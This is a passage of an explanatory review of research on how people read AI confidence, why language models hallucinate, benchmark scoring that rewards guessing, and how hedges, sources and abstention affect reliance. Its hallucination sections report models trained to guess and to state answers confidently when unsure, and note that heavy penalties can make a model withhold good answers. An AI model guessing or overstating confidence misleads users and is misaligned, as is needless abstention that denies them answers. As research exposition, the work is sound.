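The learning rates α_b and α_w set how far baseline trust and sensitivity move after each trial, and each rate has one value for when the AI was right and another for when it was wrong. If an overconfident AI reports 90% and is wrong, g − v is −0.89, because the person expected 89%. In the overconfident condition, the estimated rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so baseline trust falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the AI reports 90%, the person believes about 82%, and they now read a reported 50% as 55% instead of 65%. By the end of the 50 trials, baseline trust in this condition had fallen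 to −1.9, so the person read a reported 50% as about 13%.

In the model, people who failed to learn the reversed signal ended with an average sensitivity of 0.01, which means they had stopped using the percentage, while the successful learners reached −2.15. After a wrong answer, the learners' sensitivity changed about 30 times as fast.

Outside a laboratory, people rarely get immediate feedback on every answer. A patient may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a traveller who avoids a hotel because of a suspicious review never finds out whether the review was genuine. The signal in this experiment was also unusually informative, since someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Users of a real system would probably learn more slowly, and many would have no chance to learn.

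### Beliefs about the AI and about oneself

A person may learn how reliable an AI is at one task and then use the AI for another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning a trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, in random order. In every trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

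People carried their beliefs from one task into the next. If one person ended a task with a belief 10 points higher than another's, they began the next task about 3 to 4 points higher. This correlation could arise because some people are simply more optimistic about AI. But the AI's accuracy in the previous task also predicted people's starting beliefs when the analysis left out their earlier stated beliefs, and general optimism doesn't easily explain that. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality. This seems too strict for real systems, because a model that is good at one task may well be good at a related one. Carry-over is a mistake when the tasks have little in common, like the grammar and picture questions here.

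Within a task, people also changed their beliefs only about half as fast as they should have under probability theory. Suppose someone gives the AI a 60% chance of being right, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. One more right answer should raise it by (1 − 0.60)/10, or 4 points, to 64%. At half that rate, it rises to 62%. With ten trials per task, people's beliefs were often still somewhat inaccurate when the task ended. People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves.

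People's confidence in their own judgment can be just as mistaken. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. For half the photographs, 493 of them also saw an AI's estimate as a percentage. The AI was well calibrated and more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

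Seeing the percentage raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People with low ability gained more than people with high ability. Among people of equal ability, the gain was larger for those whose confidence in their own answers was closer to how often they were right. Being one standard deviation better on this measure added 1.4 points, about a fifth of the average gain. According to the estimates, someone of low ability who knows it gains almost 10 points, while someone of high ability who misjudges it gains less than 3.

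About 80% of the people working alone were overconfident, and 68% of those who saw the AI's estimates did worse than they would have by copying them. Low-ability participants had the most to gain from the AI, but they also tended to be the worst judges of their own ability, which often made it harder for them to benefit. The AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers (the 75th and 25th percentiles) by 34%. Caplin and colleagues calculate that the reduction would have been 61% if everyone had judged their own accuracy perfectly. This is a projection, because the experiment did not train anyone to judge their ability better. People who judge it well may also differ in other ways, although the result held when the researchers took IQ into account.

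### Which cases to automate and which to assist

Showing people an AI's confidence score, which they may misread, may do more good if the AI decides some cases by itself. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for choosing those cases and tested it on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement they saw the probability that it was true, estimated by GPT-4o (a leading OpenAI model in 2024) and adjusted by the researchers to be well calibrated. Participants could search the web, and they learned the right answer after each statement.

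Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. They did better than the AI when it gave a 50% probability that a statement was true, classifying 62% of those statements correctly. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI, so they were responding too little to its prediction. They also put in less effort on these statements, spending about 40% less time when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%.

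People may respond too little to a prediction because they undervalue the AI or because they overvalue their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the first error would have raised accuracy by 0.1 points and correcting the second by 1.7 points. Radiologists in an earlier study showed the opposite pattern. People's reduced effort only modestly affected the quality of their own information.

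To decide which cases to automate, the designer needs one curve, V(x), which is how often people are right when they see an AI probability of x. The AI alone answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer automates the case if that probability is greater than V(x) and otherwise leaves the decision to a person.

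| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees it is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | Automate |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Assist |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Assist |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | Automate |

The designer can use the same curve to decide whether people should see the exact probability. Suppose that half the statements have an AI probability of 24% and half have 81%. If people see these figures, they get 73% of the first half and 79% of the second half right, an average of 76%. If they learn only that the average probability is 52.5%, the curve predicts that they will get about 63% right. Showing the exact figure helps whenever V bends upwards, as it did here. Between 33% and 69%, however, the curve is nearly flat, so an exact figure helps little on the cases that people should decide.

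The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or on which other cases the AI decides. A second experiment with new participants tested this assumption by comparing the method's predictions with actual results under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
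| People decide everything and see one of three AI probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact AI probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The prediction for people working without AI was the furthest off, perhaps because the statements that were clear to the AI were also easier for people. The other predictions were close. The AI's probability was more useful here for dividing up the work than as advice. When people had to decide every case, seeing the exact probability added 3.4 points. When the AI decided the clear cases, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Showing three coarse levels worked as well as showing an exact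 percentage.

These results depend on the model. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues applied the old curve to predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best division of labour would give people 13.9% of the cases and raise accuracy to 86.7%. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The advantage of involving people may be even smaller, because the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The projection assumes that people would respond to Sol's percentages as they did to GPT-4o's.

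A designer may have goals besides accuracy. The method as tested treats passing a false statement as no worse than rejecting a true one, and gives no weight to having a person make the final decision. Someone who would weigh these differently can measure a different outcome in place of V.

### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities did better than people who didn't, but slightly worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern in their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* It covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where two of them teach. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

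The averages include both gains and losses. Combinations of people and AI tended to beat the better of the two alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was more accurate. One possible reason is that people who know a task better than the AI can also recognise its errors, while weaker performers often overrule it when it is right. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor showing its explanations accounted for which combinations succeeded.

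Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only a small part of the agents' work. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the fact-checking results, but it comes from comparing different studies, so it can't establish the cause.

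Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that such averages are too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. With this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations). Without it, they did slightly worse (by 0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

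None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Feedback clearly helped people interpret the percentages in the dots experiment, where they had no other basis for doing so. In the fact-checking experiment, people saw the right answer after every statement but still gave too much weight to their own information.

Combining judgements by calculation avoids that difficulty. Berger and colleagues note that people and AI together regularly outperform either alone when each judges independently and a statistical rule merges the results. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an example with more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone because people and AI made different errors, which partly cancelled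 out.

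## A proposal to stop rewarding language models for guessing

Unlike the advice in the fact-checking experiment, a chatbot's ordinary answer has no percentage attached. A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Many chatbots first search the web or write out some reasoning, which gives the model more text to work from, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the finished sentence is true. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination.

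### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct source of an estimate of a model's confidence. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which can be much lower than the total probability of all the wordings that state the same fact. Suppose a model gives 50% to "Canberra", 30% to "It's Canberra" and 15% to "The capital is Canberra". Together these add up to 95%, but no single wording gets more than 50%. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is one letter.

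Written reasoning distorts token probabilities in the other direction. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens get a high probability even if the reasoning was poor. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this in a model that was right on 63% of questions about a set of paragraphs. The average probability of its answer tokens had an expected calibration error of 0.36, so that probability must have been close to 100%. It still distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

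Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Measuring agreement solves the problem of wording if a person or another model groups the answers by meaning. But it takes several times as much computing, and it fails when a model repeats the same mistake. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 every time, so at least five of the ten answers were the same wrong number.

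The third method is to ask the model for a percentage. This works with any chatbot and any wording, but the percentage is also generated text, and is informative only if training has made it so. When Damani and colleagues asked the same model for percentages, its calibration error was 0.37 and it gave right answers no higher percentages than wrong ones. A model that is right 63% of the time would get the same results if it stated 100% for every answer.

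### What training does to confidence

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The penalty for each prediction depends on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave 90% to continuations that occur 70% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the total penalty, so pretraining tends to remove such errors. Later training rewards something else, such as answers that people prefer or that match an answer key. According to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became noticeably less so after training on human preferences.

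Damani and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding accurate percentages. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = v − (q − v)²,

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for that answer. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average, and stating 60% earns 0.36. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns at most p², so the model also gains by finding a better answer. This doesn't hold for every scoring rule that rewards honest percentages. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and the model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0%.

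The table compares the pretrained model with two versions that Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. Discrimination is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher stated confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training reward | Right | Calibration error | Discrimination | Right on other questions | Calibration error on other questions |
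|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions. Rewarding accurate confidence as well improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. However, a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), far fewer than leading models have. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by keeping the same kind of reward and also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

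### Why some errors follow from learning

Kalai and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that pretraining would produce some hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text were true. They compare generating true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. A language model can take this test if we count an item as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. They prove that

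share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of test items misjudged − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid responses and E the number of false ones. For a birthday, V/E is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to items above the cut-off and how often those items really occur. Pretraining tends to make this difference small, so a model that does badly on the test must also generate falsehoods. The factor of 2 makes sense for a birthday the model has never seen, because with no information it misjudges half the test items, but almost every date it generates is wrong.

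To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had already proved a simpler version that did not account for questions or "I don't know" answers.

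Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. They repeat falsehoods from their training text, and they miscount letters in words such as "DEEPSEEK", which they process as a few tokens instead of eight letters. A related model that spelled the word out in its reasoning counted correctly.

The proof doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the program's δ is large, meaning that its output doesn't match the frequencies of the training text. Matching those frequencies is different from giving calibrated percentages, so a chatbot could abstain often and still state accurate confidence when it answers.

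### Why guessing pays

If models can abstain, later training could in principle remove most of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false claims.

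The revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini was right slightly more often (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining.

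That comparison shows that accuracy rankings can favour the model that guesses more. It is weaker evidence that such rankings cause hallucinations, because it doesn't show why developers chose one training method over another. Damani and colleagues tested causation more directly by changing the reward and measuring the result, but they studied training rewards, not public rankings.

### A stated penalty for wrong answers

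Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The question would include a confidence threshold t and an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is higher. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

With t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.) By the C/(B + C) rule, answering then raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows the results for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

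| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | Answer |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.90 | 9 | −1.00 | Abstain |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, because a model that suits a penalty of 9 is too cautious when errors carry no penalty, and no imperfect model can suit every penalty without being told which one applies. They would also put the penalties into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test of hallucination has little influence beside hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

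To test the idea, the researchers added a simple safeguard to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The table's first two columns give accuracy when the question stated no scoring rule. The others give the average score when a model lost 1 point for each error.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated | Score, rule stated, with safeguard |
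|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when the rule was stated, the safeguard raised every score. Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard, so the models could partly adjust to a stated penalty, but they did not adjust enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, and would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

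*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the same thresholds can be used to build a training reward. For any one threshold t, the best choice stays the same if we instead give 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. The model states a confidence q, and we count it as answering whenever q is above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q + (1 − q²)/2 and a wrong one earns (1 − q²)/2. Doubling both and subtracting 1 gives 2q − q² and −q², which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. A model that states accurate percentages therefore also abstains correctly at every threshold, provided that someone applies the threshold to its percentage.

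### Current models on a test that penalises errors

The testing company Artificial Analysis designed *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to measure what a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%.

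In the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with 79% right and a net score of 67. So it must have been wrong on about 12% of questions, and abstained or answered only in part on the other 9% or so. If each error subtracted 3 points, the same answers would score 79 − 36 = 43, and if each subtracted 9 points, they would score 79 − 108 = −29. The model might abstain more often if the instructions stated those penalties.

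Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Fable 5.2 is the most knowledgeable model on this test, but its hallucination rate works out at about 12/21, or 57%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced the paper by Kalai and colleagues, explains that a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how likely its answer is to be right.

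### Objections to the threshold

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero but is useless. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues discourages this more than the hallucination rate does, because a model gives up points each time it abstains needlessly. But this incentive to answer weakens as the penalty for wrong answers rises. At t = 0.90, a model that withholds an answer that is 92% likely to be right gives up only 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20 points on average, while the user loses that answer entirely.

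The choice of threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which depends on the user and the task. Overestimating how many people a lift can carry, for example, is more dangerous than guessing wrongly at an acronym. They answer that a stated threshold at least makes the grading fair, and that testing at several thresholds avoids having to pick one. This doesn't help with ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before answering. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds perfectly and still have no good way to choose one when the user hasn't given it.

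Errors made with high confidence are harder to prevent. If a false claim is common in the training text, a model may assign it 95% confidence on every attempt and will answer at any of the thresholds above. A heavy penalty lowers the model's score but does not help it distinguish this claim from a true one. Other errors come from a mismatch between the model's internal confidence and its wording. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Penalties seem better suited to these errors, because the model already has the information it needs to abstain.

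The scheme works poorly for longer answers. A biography may contain thirty claims, two of them false, and a single mark of right, wrong or "I don't know" can't describe it. The scheme also gives no credit for a useful hedge such as "sometime in autumn". Many benchmarks use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, so a penalty can't discourage those errors.

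### What developers have adopted

Developers have accepted the general principle more readily than the stated thresholds. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't give numbers. In early 2026, Anthropic reported a net score for Claude Opus 4.6, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues cite that score as a better measure than accuracy, and suggest including the scoring rule in the questions so that the model can take it into account.

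A developer can report such a score and still release a model that abstains less than the one before it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

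## Hedges, sources and refusals in chatbot answers

A language model's internal confidence helps readers only if something on the screen conveys it. When a chatbot doesn't give its confidence as a percentage, readers have to judge its answer by other cues, such as whether it hedges, how much it explains and whether it links to a source. Researchers have tested several of these cues on answers they already knew to be right or wrong.

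### How reliable readers think a model is

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. They calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

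When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the token probabilities favoured the right one 75% to 78% of the time, but readers' estimates favoured it only 59% to 60% of the time. The token probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information that was missing from the explanations. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

A second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence. The shortest contained only that statement and the answer, about nine words, while the longest were typically 64 to 115 words. Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations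 (54% of pairs) than with the shortest (57%).

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" before an answer with a low probability. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy than with ordinary explanations, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better. This simulates a chatbot whose hedges are consistently informative, but nobody in the experiment used one, so the result can't show what readers would learn from such a chatbot over time.

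The matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does little to help readers who have no other way to find the right one.

### Hedges in the first person

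Hedges may help people more when they can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. The first group saw answers with no hedges. In the second group, half the answers had a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and in the third, half had an impersonal one ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

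People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw none. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy appeared to rise because people agreed less often with the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

On a yes-or-no question, people answer correctly by agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Since the AI was right half the time, people's accuracy could rise only if their agreement with wrong answers fell by more than their agreement with right ones. Such a difference is surprising at first, because random hedges give no hint about which answers are wrong. A likely explanation is that the hedges prompted some people to look further, and what they found helped them tell right answers from wrong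 ones.

### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Explanations did not help with overreliance in the 2021 law-school experiment by Bansal and colleagues, although a weak argument had seemed likely to expose a wrong answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, cite a 2023 finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that the value of an explanation depends on how much effort it takes to check the answer. On this account, an explanation helps when it makes an error easier to find.

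Suppose a reader thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour. A check that always catches the error would save 12 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if a link cuts it to five minutes, but not if it takes a 15-minute search. But if a fluent explanation has persuaded the reader that the risk is only 5%, the check appears to save just three minutes, and the reader won't open the link.

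Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. These people looked for sources and took contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves.

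| Cue | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | No such cases | Lower than with a consistent explanation or none |

Of the cues in the table, only sources moved reliance in the right direction on both kinds of answer. The evidence on contradictions is weaker. They occurred in only three explanations, and the researchers did not add them at random, so people may have had other reasons to doubt those answers. Explanations and sources each made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which could discourage checking even when an answer is wrong.

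A link can also reassure people who never open it. Participants in the 2024 medical experiment rarely clicked on the sources. Biswas and Lin cite research by Ding and colleagues in which citations could raise trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. The benefit Kim and colleagues measured may therefore depend on how good the sources are and how motivated people are to read them.

Readers can catch a contradiction in an answer without checking a source, but they have to notice it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In their second study, with 604 people, the machine video made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. That video explained how a model generates text, so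 knowing something about how models work may help readers stay alert to contradictions.

### Answers that a chatbot withholds

A chatbot can abstain instead of hedging a doubtful answer, and this may change how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. People picked an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

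The AI advised one group on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and on two of the eight decisions it displayed "No advice available." On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups in the same way, always recommending an option the person had not chosen.

| People's view of their own financial skill | Accepted advice from an AI that always advised | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes abstained |
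|---|---|---|
| Top 30% (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the fall among the less confident people was small enough to be due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, the AI's abstaining seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted its advice. When their first choice was poor, experts who received constant advice accepted the advice 57% of the time early in the session and 41% later. With the AI that abstained, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

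Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice tires experts because they have to weigh every recommendation against their own opinion. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference in acceptance needs another explanation. One possible explanation is irritation, because where the AI abstained for one group, it recommended an alternative to the other, sometimes to people who had already made a good choice. However, the researchers found no sign that the number of such disagreements mattered.

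All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the experiment did not test reliance on wrong advice. The AI also abstained at random. A system that withheld its least reliable answers would give better advice on average, so people would have more reason to accept it. But if self-rated experts simply become more receptive, they may also accept more of the remaining errors.

### Doubting an answer and checking it

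A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund wants the refund, and may never consider whether the answer is true. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews evidence relevant to such chatbots, which people reasonably take to speak for a company, hospital or employer. It distinguishes doubting an answer from checking it and from acting on it. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error.

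All 18 studies in the main table examine whether people relied on the AI, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. Most of the studies did not involve an organisation's own chatbot, so researchers don't know whether people check answers less when the chatbot carries a familiar name.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, directly recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on which web sources conflict, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot gave the right answer to half of them (here, the Champawat tigress) and a plausible wrong one to the rest (a mosquito). One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and an opening that praised the question. Everyone could search the web or use other chatbots, and a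 browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = 0.03). Someone who would agree with the neutral chatbot's wrong answers half the time would agree with the warm one's about 67% of the time. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked or how often their final answers were right.

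Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened pages other than AI tools for every question, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to open such pages, but they opened them about as often for right answers as for wrong ones. When people singled out a question for checking, they did so because they thought it was too hard for a chatbot. This belief also led them to reject correct answers.

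Consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, while opening ordinary web pages was not. People chose where to look, so this doesn't establish that the AI tools helped. The questions also put ordinary searching at a disadvantage, because the researchers had picked them for their misleading search results.

### Checking in real conversations

Biswas and Lin analyzed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of real conversations, rather than from experiments, in which people know that someone is studying their answers. Each exchange consisted of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. A language model classified a response as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?") and as challenging if it disputed or corrected the answer.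 Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these 368,644 exchanges.

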